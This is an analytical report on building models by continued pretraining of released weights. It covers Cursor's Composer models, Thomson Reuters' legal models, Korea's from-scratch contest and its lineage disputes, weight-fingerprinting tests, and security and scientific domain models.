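CursorBench consists of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers, SWE-bench Multilingual uses real bugs from public projects, and Terminal-Bench uses command-line tasks. Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 is largest on CursorBench, which most resembles the data Cursor trained on. Cursor also ran all three tests with its own agent software, which Composer 2 had been trained with and Kimi K2.5 had not. Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, only 0.7 points below Composer 2, and 50.8 on Terminal-Bench, about 11 points below. Cursor's training may therefore have done little for bug-fixing beyond fitting the model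 to Cursor's tools. The Terminal-Bench gap is better evidence of a real improvement.

### What a quarter of the compute means

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's training (*Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, The Indian Express, 2026). In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, trained from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. According to Cursor's page on Composer 2.5, the company's own share of the compute was 85%.

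| Model | Moonshot's share | Cursor's share | Added compute per unit inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | About 25% | About 75% | 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 85% | 5.7 |

If Cursor counted both the same way, it nearly doubled its added compute between the two models. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a Cursor chart that splits the inherited 15% equally between Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, and K2.5. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing and technology firm, puts the pretraining behind the base at 15.5 trillion tokens. If that was the Kimi K2 run, it took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor's added compute for Composer 2.5 would then be about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to what Meta used to pretrain its largest Llama 3 model. The FLOP figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because both inputs come from secondary pages and Cursor hasn't defined what it counts as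 compute.

A base model's share of the total compute doesn't measure how much it contributes to the result. Kimi K2.5 made up 25% of the total compute in March and 15% in May, although its weights were the same, because Cursor had added more compute on top. Returns on compute also diminish. In Cursor's own runs, Kimi K2.5 without any of Cursor's training scored 88% as high as Composer 2 on SWE-bench Multilingual, 77% as high on Terminal-Bench and 59% as high on CursorBench. These percentages are far above a quarter, but they don't measure the base's true contribution either, because test scores don't add up like compute.

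The order of training also matters, because reinforcement learning can only reward a model that sometimes succeeds. A model with random weights would never fix a bug, however much of this training it received. Cursor's three-quarters of the training was useful only because someone else had already done the first quarter.

If Cursor had repeated Moonshot's training as efficiently as Moonshot and then done everything else the same way, Composer 2 would have taken a third more compute than Cursor used, and Composer 2.5 about 18% more. By this measure, the release saved a moderate amount of compute for a company that could already afford the larger part. The percentages don't include what Cursor saved by not having to collect a general training corpus, design a trillion-parameter model, or pay for the experiments and failed runs that come before a successful one.

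The percentages also don't show whether Cursor had passed the crossover point, because they combine continued pretraining with reinforcement learning, which a model trained from scratch would also have needed. Only the continued-pretraining part should be compared with the crossovers in ATLAS or in the upcycling experiments.

### How the origin came out

Cursor's launch announcement on 19 March 2026 mentioned continued pretraining but did not name the base model. Outsiders identified it as Kimi K2.5 within about a day, though accounts differ on who did so. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* credits a developer called Fynn, who found an identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in a response from Cursor's interface. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model. Cursor's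 co-founder Aman Sanger then called the omission of the base model "a miss".

Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and explained that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks ran the model during reinforcement learning, and Cursor did the training. Moonshot had published the weights under a modified version of the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and changes. According to Digital Applied, it was still publicly unresolved in May whether that licence obliged Cursor to credit Kimi. The terms of the partnership aren't public and may have settled the question.

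Such cases can be hard to count. Cursor had more than a million daily users and did not intend to hide its continued pretraining, yet the public learned which base model it used only through a technical slip or the original developer's own interest. Outsiders would have much less to examine if a company never offered its model to the public.

### From Kimi to training from scratch

Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 on Terminal-Bench, up from 61.7 for Composer 2, and 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, up from 73.7. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and gave the model written hints at the points where it had gone wrong, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the extra compute. On an independent index of coding agents, Composer 2.5 scored 63, compared with 67 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at high settings, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an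 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Cursor did not move to a newer released base after that. When it launched Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. The Cursor team had noted in March that its 1.04-trillion-parameter model was probably smaller than competing closed models of similar ability. Further training would not have made it larger, and Cursor now had access to one of the world's largest computing clusters. The decision fits the idea that released weights become less attractive to developers once they have the compute to train a bigger model. However, Cursor didn't give this as its reason, and it was also becoming part of a company that trains its own models.

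The two companies released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Cursor described it as its most powerful model yet, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). It is unclear whether this was the model Cursor had been training from scratch. Clubic's *xAi n'est pas mort* (2026) reports that Musk had said Grok 4.5 was trained with added Cursor data, while an internal memo described a jointly developed model. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August and renamed the product Grok Build in November.

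### Thomson Reuters and the claim to have nearly removed forgetting

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases and owns the Reuters news agency, added much less compute than Cursor. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues) describes two models for legal, tax and news work that the company trained further from Alibaba releases. Thomson-1.0-Large started from Qwen3.5-397B, and Thomson-1.0-Small, whose weights the company has published, started from Qwen3.6-35B. Chen and colleagues chose post-trained models as both starting points to keep the abilities that Alibaba's post-training had added.

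The work had three stages:

1. They changed the values the model expresses, partly by editing its weights directly and partly by training it on pairs of better and worse answers.
2. They continued pretraining on the company's own documents, which they had first rewritten to look more like post-training data. They then merged model weights to recover general abilities that this training would otherwise have damaged.
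3. They trained the model on further pairs of answers and then with reinforcement learning, including on long research tasks.

The final run for the large model took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in chip time, out of a total development cost of about $40 million. If all 368 of Thomson Reuters's Nvidia B200 chips ran throughout at the speed Meta's Llama Team reported for older H100s, the run used about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. B200s are faster, so the total could be two or three times higher. Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much text it used for Qwen3.5. If it used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen3, training the base model took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 5 to 14 times what Thomson Reuters added.

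Chen and colleagues claim to have almost eliminated forgetting. To monitor it, they built CapTrack, a collection of public tests of what a model can do, what it does by default and how well it follows required formats. They kept only 10 to 15% of the questions, chosen to be as varied as possible, so they could test many checkpoints and measure how much each had changed from the original model. They used a larger set of tests for the final results. The table also includes Snowdon, a version of the same Alibaba model that went through the change of values but not the later stages.

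| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal (average of 10) | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Average of 24 tests | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |

The results support a weaker version of the claim. Chen and colleagues name coding as the only area with mild forgetting, but factual accuracy fell by 2.5 points and robustness by 6.4. Political neutrality and long documents together account for about half of the rise in the overall average. Snowdon already had most of the gain on long documents, so that part didn't come from the legal text. It also had most of the losses in coding and factual accuracy. Continued pretraining and the stages after it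 therefore seem to have done little lasting damage, which is a good result for a model that learned a new field. But this result covers the whole sequence, including the merging and later training that repaired damage from continued pretraining.

CapTrack may also have been a poor measure of coding ability. It tests mainly short programming exercises, while the final tests use long agent tasks, so the team could have missed the decline as it happened. In mathematics, CapTrack and the final tests share some public tests, so the evidence of good retention is slightly less independent than it appears.

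Chen and colleagues argue that a company's dependence on the original release will matter less over time, because it can start each new generation from its own previous checkpoint. The share of compute inherited from that release would shrink, as it did between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. But Thomson Reuters trains mostly for law, tax and news, and its model is already well behind the leading models at coding (39.9, compared with 66.8 for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3). To keep up in areas it doesn't train for, the company would have to pay for that training itself or start again from a newer release.

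## How investigators and regulators treat inherited weights

Cursor named its base model only after outsiders had identified it. Developers have a stronger reason to keep quiet about inherited weights when a government has asked for a model built from scratch, as South Korea's did in a contest announced in June 2025. According to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), the state gives the competing teams computing power, data and money for recruiting, judges them about every six months and drops the weakest. The total budget is about $350 million. The first five teams were Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, which had earlier enlarged Mistral 7B into SOLAR 10.7B.

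South Korea's science ministry wanted a model that a Korean team had designed and pretrained itself and ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign models, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. KoreaTechDesk reports that the ministry looks for random initial weights and a complete training record as technical evidence.

### The claim against Solar Open

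On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's contest entry, Solar Open 100B, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had compared the two models' layer-normalisation weights, a small set of numbers that rescale the signal inside each layer, and press reports put the similarity at 96.8%. The next day Upstage showed its training logs, checkpoints and loss curves at a public session in Seoul, which was broadcast on YouTube. On 3 January Ko apologised and said he had gone public before cross-checking his analysis, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

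The logs were useful because a model with random weights starts with a high loss. It gives every vocabulary entry nearly equal probability, so its loss is about the natural logarithm of the number of entries. For Solar Open's 196,608 entries, that is about 12.2, whereas a trained model has a loss of around 2 on ordinary text. A high starting loss isn't conclusive alone, since an inherited model also starts with a high loss if its developer gives it a new vocabulary. The early checkpoints are stronger evidence because an examiner can load them and compare them with the suspected parent.

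KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage also said only 0.0004% of Solar Open's parameters matched GLM's. This is probably a misunderstanding, because the figure seems to be the share of the model that Ko had examined. Two sets of 4,096 normalisation weights in each of 48 layers come to about 393,000 parameters, or 0.0004% of a 102-billion-parameter model. The figure doesn't show whether the other parameters match.

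### Why the similarity test misled

Ko used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Normalisation weights start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so lists of them from any two models point in roughly the same direction. If the values in two unrelated lists typically vary from their averages by a fraction c, the expected cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + c²). A variation of 20% gives 0.96, close to the figure in the accusation.

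Pearson correlation avoids the problem by subtracting each list's average first, so it compares only the pattern of ups and downs. Ko's company, Sionic AI, repeated the analysis with Pearson correlation in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The company also added INTELLECT-3, which another group made by instruction tuning GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which is unrelated to either. The table shows the results for the layer where each pair looked most alike.

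| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

With 4,096 values in each list, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.016 in either direction, so Solar Open's pattern is no closer to GLM's than an unrelated model's would be. Matching layers were also hardly more alike than mismatched ones (average cosine 0.950 against 0.940), whereas a copied model should show a clear difference.

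The corrected test doesn't prove that Solar Open was independent, because INTELLECT-3 is a lightly modified model and nobody in this dispute tested whether the pattern in normalisation weights survives hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. Sionic AI itself concluded that these weights are too small a part of a model to decide the question. Upstage's training record is much better evidence.

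### The claim against Huawei

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture of experts released in 2025, had a stronger statistical case behind it and no such record to settle it. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had upcycled the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, set out the group's method:

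1. Take the four weight matrices of each attention block and compute the standard deviation of the numbers in each.
2. Plot each of the four values from the first layer to the last, which gives four curves per model.
3. Rescale every curve to the same average and spread, and stretch the shorter ones if the models differ in depth.
4. Correlate the matching curves of the two models.

The researchers avoided normalisation weights, which a developer can easily alter, and preferred attention weights to feed-forward blocks, which upcycling may change. The attention weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu's feed-forward curves also matched Qwen's. As a check, the researchers compared Qwen1.5-MoE with the dense 1.8-billion-parameter model from which Alibaba is known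 to have upcycled it, and the curves were again very similar. Accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, according to TMTPost (2025).

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. It said that Pangu Pro MoE was not based on further training of another manufacturer's model and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also said it followed open-source licence requirements. Following those requirements could explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse another company's code without using its weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives.

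The correlation is suspicious, but it isn't proof. Correlations between models within the Qwen family ran from 0.4 to 0.9, so little separates a high score from one that would show descent. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later applied the same measure to many more pairs. Models that shared a base always scored high, but the scores of independently trained models overlapped considerably with those of models from the same series, even around a cut-off of 0.92 on the paper's rescaled score. A low score is therefore good evidence against descent, but a high one is not conclusive.

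Yoon and colleagues also use a circular argument. They take Pangu's resemblance to Qwen as proof that their fingerprint survives training on 13 trillion tokens, the amount Huawei reports (they give 15 trillion in their conclusion), but this assumes that Pangu came from Qwen. Their confirmed cases were fine-tuned models and one small upcycled model.

If Huawei did start from Qwen and then trained on 13 trillion tokens, the inherited weights may not have saved it much computation. In the OLMoE experiment, a model trained from scratch caught up with one built from an existing model's weights after about 500 billion tokens, although the advantage from a 14-billion-parameter parent could well last longer. Traces of a parent model can remain after that advantage is gone, so a test of descent can't measure how much the parent helped. Logs and early checkpoints like Upstage's would show whether Huawei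 started from random weights.

### Better tests and their limits

Investigators need such tests because developers rarely document where a model came from. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, list no parent, according to Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*. Their tool combines four kinds of evidence:

- the layer-by-layer curves that HonestAGI used
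- the normalisation weights and similar short lists
- a direct comparison of about half a million weights from matching positions for each type of matrix
- the singular values of selected matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in its main directions

Comparing weights directly is the most decisive method when possible, because fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a model's weights. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity score of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

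Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent. It identified the right parent every time and raised no false alarms in 107 wrong pairings. Two of the 13 had gone through continued pretraining, including Code Llama 7B, which was trained on 500 billion additional tokens. The results are encouraging, but 500 billion tokens is far fewer than the 13 trillion Huawei claims.

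Actors with the resources for long training runs are best able to defeat these tests. The tool reported no match for SOLAR 10.7B because its extra layers ruled out a layer-by-layer comparison with Mistral 7B. No weight test can detect that a developer trained a model only on another model's answers. A developer can also defeat direct comparison by reordering or rotating a model's internal units, which doesn't change its output. These changes preserve singular values, which *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) evaluated on pruned, merged and upcycled models. Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim to catch an adversary who has the resources for large-scale retraining, and they describe every positive result as consistent with descent.

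Chen and colleagues report that their measure, which uses the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values, separates independent models from members of the same series better than HonestAGI's. For a matrix whose numbers average about zero, this is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, which doesn't affect correlation. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from adding the feed-forward blocks, which an upcycler can partly randomise, as in Drop-Upcycling.

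### Whose weights count in Korea

Upstage passed the first round of the Korean contest on 15 January 2026, but Naver Cloud did not. One of Naver's models, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, used a vision encoder (a network that turns images into numbers for the language model) from Alibaba's Qwen family. Kan and colleagues say it also used a Qwen audio encoder. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said Naver had used the encoder weights as they were, when it should have cleared them and retrained on its own data, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). Bizhankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated* reports that he compared reusing weights to free-riding on someone else's learning.

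Naver replied that the encoders were a minor part of the system and that it had its own encoders. Digital Today reports that Naver had presented a different model as its main entry and said it had developed the core of its foundation model entirely from scratch. The two sides also disagree about how clear the rule was. Ryu said the project guidelines had included relevant examples. Kan and colleagues say the teams had already submitted their models when the government decided that foreign architectures were allowed and that every component, however minor, had to start from cleared weights. The ministry promised more detailed criteria for the second round, possibly with graded scoring.

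Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, questioned whether training from scratch should be the test. In his view, a country needs the right and the ability to modify and run a model, and it can have both with borrowed weights. The country would still depend on the supplier for newer models.

Small companies could still compete under the rule. Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 people, joined as a replacement and trained its model from scratch. Kan and colleagues estimate that the compute cost about $15 million, including experiments. Motif had the best benchmark scores in the second round but was eliminated in August, after the expert reviewers and user testers ranked it last.

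Upstage advanced again, evidently with Solar Open 2, a mixture-of-experts model with 250 billion parameters. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company carried over 5.69 billion of these (2.3%) from Solar Open 1: the vocabulary tables, the normalisation weights, the attention weights that still fitted and one expert that processes every token. It started the other 320 experts from random weights, partly because copying the old 128 to fill 320 places could have left them too similar, the problem that slows upcycled models.

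In a test on a slightly smaller model, the version with inherited weights reached a loss of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens, while one with random weights needed 21.5 billion. The difference of 8.9 billion tokens (about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP) is less than 0.1% of the roughly 12 trillion tokens in the full run. The difference was still growing when the models reached that loss, so the final saving may have been larger.

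A literal reading of a ban on reusing any pretrained weights would exclude Solar Open 2. The ministry evidently cared about where the weights came from, since Upstage's chain of models began with its own randomly initialized weights, while Naver's encoders trace back to Alibaba. How much was inherited made no difference in either case.

### Counting weights or counting compute

A rule based on the origin of weights treats very different projects alike. An actor that trains a foreign 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens, using 1/150 of the original compute, would fail Korea's test. So would Cursor with Composer 2, although it added three times the compute used to train its base model.

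A rule based on added compute would separate the two, but regulators would have to define the baseline carefully. If they compared each model only with the one immediately before it, a company could add a large amount of compute in small steps without ever crossing the threshold. Regulators would also have to decide whether reinforcement learning counts, because much of Cursor's compute went into it.

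Counting inherited and added compute together better indicates what the finished model can do, but it can make a group that added little compute responsible for a very large model. A group that used 4.2 × 10²² FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B further would have a model with a total of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, of which it contributed roughly a thousandth. Composer 2.5 would have nearly the same total, about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the rough estimate from secondary figures, but Cursor would have contributed 85% of it.

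Either calculation requires knowing how much compute the original developer used, which outsiders often have to guess. For example, the compute Thomson Reuters added to Qwen3.5 could be anywhere from 7 to 20% of the original, so a regulator could not tell whether the company had exceeded a 10% threshold.

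## Security and life-science models built on open bases

Some groups continue pretraining a released model on text from one technical field. In 2025 the American network company Cisco trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 5 billion tokens of cybersecurity text. The same year, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on about a thousand times as much text, half of it scientific. Cisco added less than 0.04% to the tokens its base model had been trained on, and the Shanghai team probably added about 14%.

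### Why a specialist corpus helps

General web text contains little from any one technical field, and the filters that clean it can remove more. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* that the English-language filter of a popular web corpus would discard descriptions of software vulnerabilities, because code, abbreviations and sentence fragments don't look like English. Models tend to recall facts poorly when they have seen them only a few times, so a model can learn facts from a few billion well-chosen tokens that it did not learn from trillions of general ones.

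Ordinary tokenizers also split chemical notation inefficiently, such as C1CCCC1 for cyclopentane. *Intern-S1* (2025), the Shanghai team's report, describes a tokenizer that detects molecules and proteins and splits them by their own rules. It fits up to 70% more characters of molecular notation into each token than other models do. It also gives the letter C separate embeddings in a molecule, a DNA sequence and a multiple-choice answer.

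A model can learn from raw text which category a vulnerability belongs to, but to find one in a running system it must work through many steps, use software tools and recover from mistakes. Developers teach these skills mainly in post-training. Kassianik and colleagues tested their base model only on multiple-choice questions and one classification task, since a model that has only been pretrained often fails to follow instructions.

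### Two security models on Llama 3.1 8B

Cisco's model, Foundation-Sec-8B, took about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP of further training, or roughly a week on one H100 at the speed Meta's Llama Team reported. Its score on 2,500 questions about threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods, rose from 62.3 to 66.2. Its score on a test of identifying the underlying weakness behind a reported vulnerability rose from 63.0 to 72.0, slightly above Llama 3.1 70B's 70.9. The model gained nothing on CyberMetric, a broader test of security knowledge, and lost about a point on another, SecBench. Its MMLU score fell from 61.7 to 59.3, perhaps because Cisco trained it only on security text, with no general text replayed to limit forgetting.

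Most of Foundation-Sec's final ability came from Llama 3.1 8B. The threat-intelligence questions have four options each, so guessing would score 25, and Llama's margin over guessing was about nine-tenths of Foundation-Sec's. On the vulnerability test, Llama scored seven-eighths as high as Foundation-Sec.

The security company Trend Micro did something similar with the post-trained version of the same model. Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Primus*, trained it twice on 2.76 billion tokens and reported a 15.9% gain in an aggregate score. That percentage is hard to interpret because the aggregate is the sum of the scores on six tests minus the average error on a seventh, which asks the model to rate how severe a vulnerability is. The subtraction shrinks the total and so inflates percentage changes, and about half of the gain comes from lower error on the seventh test. The average score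 on the other six tests rose from 59.4 to 62.5, close to Foundation-Sec's average gain of 2.9 points across its four security tests.

Yu and colleagues also tested how much post-training helps without the specialist corpus. They trained both plain Llama and their security-trained version to imitate worked solutions to security problems from OpenAI's o1-preview. On practice questions for CISSP, a professional security certificate, plain Llama scored 72.9 when prompted to reason step by step and 75.8 after the imitation training. The security-trained version scored 77.8 after the same training. About three of the five points gained therefore came from post-training and about two from the specialist corpus. Judging by the published scores, the test probably had roughly 500 questions, so the two-point difference is about ten questions and could be chance.

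Neither company compared its model with one trained from scratch on security text. By Chinchilla's rule, 5.1 billion tokens would suit a model of about 255 million parameters, which would hardly compete with an 8-billion-parameter one.

### Continued pretraining or a newer general model

A group that wants a better security model could instead download a newer general one, and Cisco's 2026 follow-up provides data for comparing the two options. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned Foundation-Sec-8B into a reasoning model with about two million worked examples, over a quarter of them about security, followed by reinforcement learning. They give the size of the original corpus as 8 billion tokens instead of 5.1 billion, without explaining the difference. They tested the models on ten security benchmarks, five of which appear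 here with the average of all ten.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec, instruction-tuned | Qwen3-8B | Foundation-Sec, reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-intelligence questions | 60.7 | 65.0 | 64.9 | 69.1 | 81.9 |
| Causes of vulnerabilities | 53.1 | 70.4 | 54.2 | 75.3 | 72.8 |
| Causes, entries from 2024 and 2025 | 47.3 | 61.6 | 46.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| CyberMetric | 85.1 | 84.7 | 90.3 | 84.3 | 94.1 |
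| SecBench | 74.9 | 74.4 | 83.5 | 72.5 | 88.8 |
| Average of ten tests | 60.9 | 67.2 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 80.6 |

Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size with no specialist training, scored slightly higher on average than the instruction-tuned Foundation-Sec, though it had the advantage of reasoning before it answered. Against the reasoning version of Foundation-Sec, it scored higher on five tests and lower on five. The specialist models lead mainly in matching vulnerabilities to their causes, where they beat Qwen3-8B by 15 to 24 points. That lead persisted on entries from 2024 and 2025, so the models probably did more than memorise catalogue pages.

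GPT-5, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, beat the reasoning version of Cisco's model on eight of the ten tests and lost the two on vulnerability causes by at most 2.5 points. Continued pretraining on a few billion tokens is still a cheap option for a defender who needs a model for one narrow task on private machines, but it doesn't make up for a weak base across the whole field. Training Qwen3-8B on the same security text might have combined a stronger base with the benefits of that text, but Cisco published no such test.

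Some published gains also depend on who does the testing. Yu and colleagues reported that Primus-Merged, an instruction-tuned version whose weights they merged with Llama's, beat Llama by 2.4 points on the threat-intelligence questions. When Cisco's researchers tested the two models with different prompts, Primus-Merged scored 60.4 and Llama 60.7, though Primus-Merged still led by 13 points on vulnerability causes. A 70-billion-parameter Primus model scored 66.4 on that test, below the general Llama 3.3 70B's 68.4. The two have different bases, but the result is consistent with larger models having already learned more of what a specialist corpus would teach.

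The only comparison with retrieval is indirect. Google's SecGemini combines a reasoning version of Gemini Flash with access to live threat data. Kassianik and colleagues quote its scores as 86.3 on the threat-intelligence questions and 86.1 on vulnerability causes, against 66.2 and 72.0 for Foundation-Sec-8B. SecGemini's underlying model is also stronger, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of retrieval alone. GPT-5 came within about four points of SecGemini on the questions but fell 13 short on vulnerability causes. This suggests that retrieval helps most when the answer is a catalogue entry, which is also where continued pretraining helped most.

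### From medical models to Intern-S1

Medicine was an early field for continued pretraining. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) applied it to a 70-billion-parameter model. *Me LLaMA* (2024) trained Llama 2 further on 129 billion tokens of biomedical papers, hospital notes and general text, in a ratio of 15 to 1 to 4. The general text, about 26 billion tokens, came from an open reconstruction of Llama's pretraining data and served as replay.

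Shanghai AI Laboratory trained its model, Intern-S1, on a much larger scale. Intern-S1 combines Qwen3-235B, a mixture of experts, with a separate network for reading images. The lab trained it on 5 trillion tokens of text, more than 2.5 trillion of them from scientific sources, and then on about 250 billion tokens of mixed images and text. The text stage took about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If Alibaba trained the base on the 36 trillion tokens reported for Qwen3, that training took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times as much. The true scientific share of the text may be somewhat lower, because human checkers judged that only about half of the web text the lab had selected for each field belonged to it.

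The team used a scaling law it had fitted to predict a final training loss of about 1.16, and the run ended between 1.17 and 1.18. A team with enough compute can evidently fit a scaling law that works for its own continued pretraining.

The table compares Intern-S1 with its base and with Kimi K2, a larger general model that Moonshot AI released in 2025.

| Test | Qwen3-235B | Intern-S1 | Kimi K2 |
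|---|---|---|---|
| SmolInstruct (small molecules) | 28.7 | 51.0 | 48.1 |
| ChemBench (chemistry questions) | 75.8 | 83.4 | 75.3 |
| MatBench (properties of materials) | 52.1 | 75.0 | 61.7 |
| ProteinLMBench (protein questions) | 59.8 | 63.1 | 66.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 82.2 | 83.5 | 82.7 |

Intern-S1 improved on Qwen3 most in molecules and materials, where Qwen3 had been weakest, and lost no general knowledge. The average score on the four specialist tests rose from 54.1 to 68.1, so the base alone reached about four-fifths of the final score. Kimi K2 averaged 63.0 on the same tests. Switching to it would have given a group nearly two-thirds of the improvement, but would have required running a model more than four times the size.

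The gains can't all be credited to the scientific text. After continued pretraining, the Shanghai team trained the model on instruction data in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, then used reinforcement learning on more than a thousand kinds of task, some of them scientific. Such training helps on tasks with a fixed answer format, like those in SmolInstruct, and the team published no full-size model that skipped one of the stages. In a small trial comparing base and post-trained models as starting points, the post-trained model was better only at coding, and the team concluded that starting from a post-trained model is acceptable.

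Intern-S1 is the only project in this section with enough text to make training from scratch a serious alternative. It used 5 trillion tokens, and the ATLAS formula estimates that training a dense 70-billion-parameter model from scratch becomes the better choice above 2.1 trillion. But the formula is a rough guide at this size, and the Shanghai team also wanted Qwen3's reasoning and coding abilities. The team said it started from existing models to make better use of its compute and to concentrate on science.

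*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes the team's next model. The team enlarged Intern-S1 to one trillion parameters by adding experts and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens of text and images. To keep training stable, they divided the experts into groups and started each group with the experts that Intern-S1's router had ranked first or second. In a trial on a smaller model, this version slightly outperformed the unenlarged one after 2,000 steps, while spreading the lower-ranked experts across the groups lowered the score by more than 20 points. On the same assumption about Qwen3, Alibaba's training still accounted for about 36 of the 47 trillion tokens used to train the new model and its predecessors.

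The Shanghai team claims that Intern-S1-Pro beats specialised models on several scientific tasks even when the training data are similar, and attributes this to the model's size and its joint training on general and scientific tasks. If the result holds elsewhere, a large general base is more useful to a scientific project than a model devoted to the field.

### A model of cells

Cell2Sentence represents a cell as text that a language model can read by listing the names of its genes from most to least active. A simple formula converts the order back into approximate activity levels. According to *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026), one such model started from Pythia-410M, a small open English-language model, and trained on the 200 most active genes in each of more than 57 million human and mouse cells. Given a cell type, it generates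 a gene list for a plausible new cell of that type.

The case for starting from released weights is weaker here than for the security models. The training set contains more than 11 billion gene names, and a model of this size needs only about 8 billion tokens under Chinchilla's rule, so a developer could reasonably train one from scratch. Pythia's English pretraining helps with instructions but provides little information about the order of genes in a cell. The benchmark doesn't show how much the base contributed, because its researchers estimated that using the model at full scale would take several weeks on one chip and considered that prohibitive.

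### What the scores imply about misuse

Security and biology knowledge can help attackers as well as defenders, but the published tests measure little of what an attack requires. The security benchmarks test whether models can answer questions, classify vulnerabilities and extract techniques from reports, but not whether they can break into a system. Cisco did not design Foundation-Sec for programming, and the model showed no gain on the HumanEval programming problems. The instruction-tuned version solved 82.3% of them, the same as Llama 3.1 8B, and the reasoning version solved 79.9%.

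The evidence on biology is more limited. Intern-S1's 3.3-point gain on ProteinLMBench amounts to about 31 of 944 multiple-choice questions, barely distinguishable from chance variation. The other published tests of the model cover general reasoning, chemistry, materials, physics, microscopy and earth science, and none measures misuse. A small gain on a knowledge test also doesn't show that the risk is low, because a model could help someone with laboratory work in ways that such questions don't capture.

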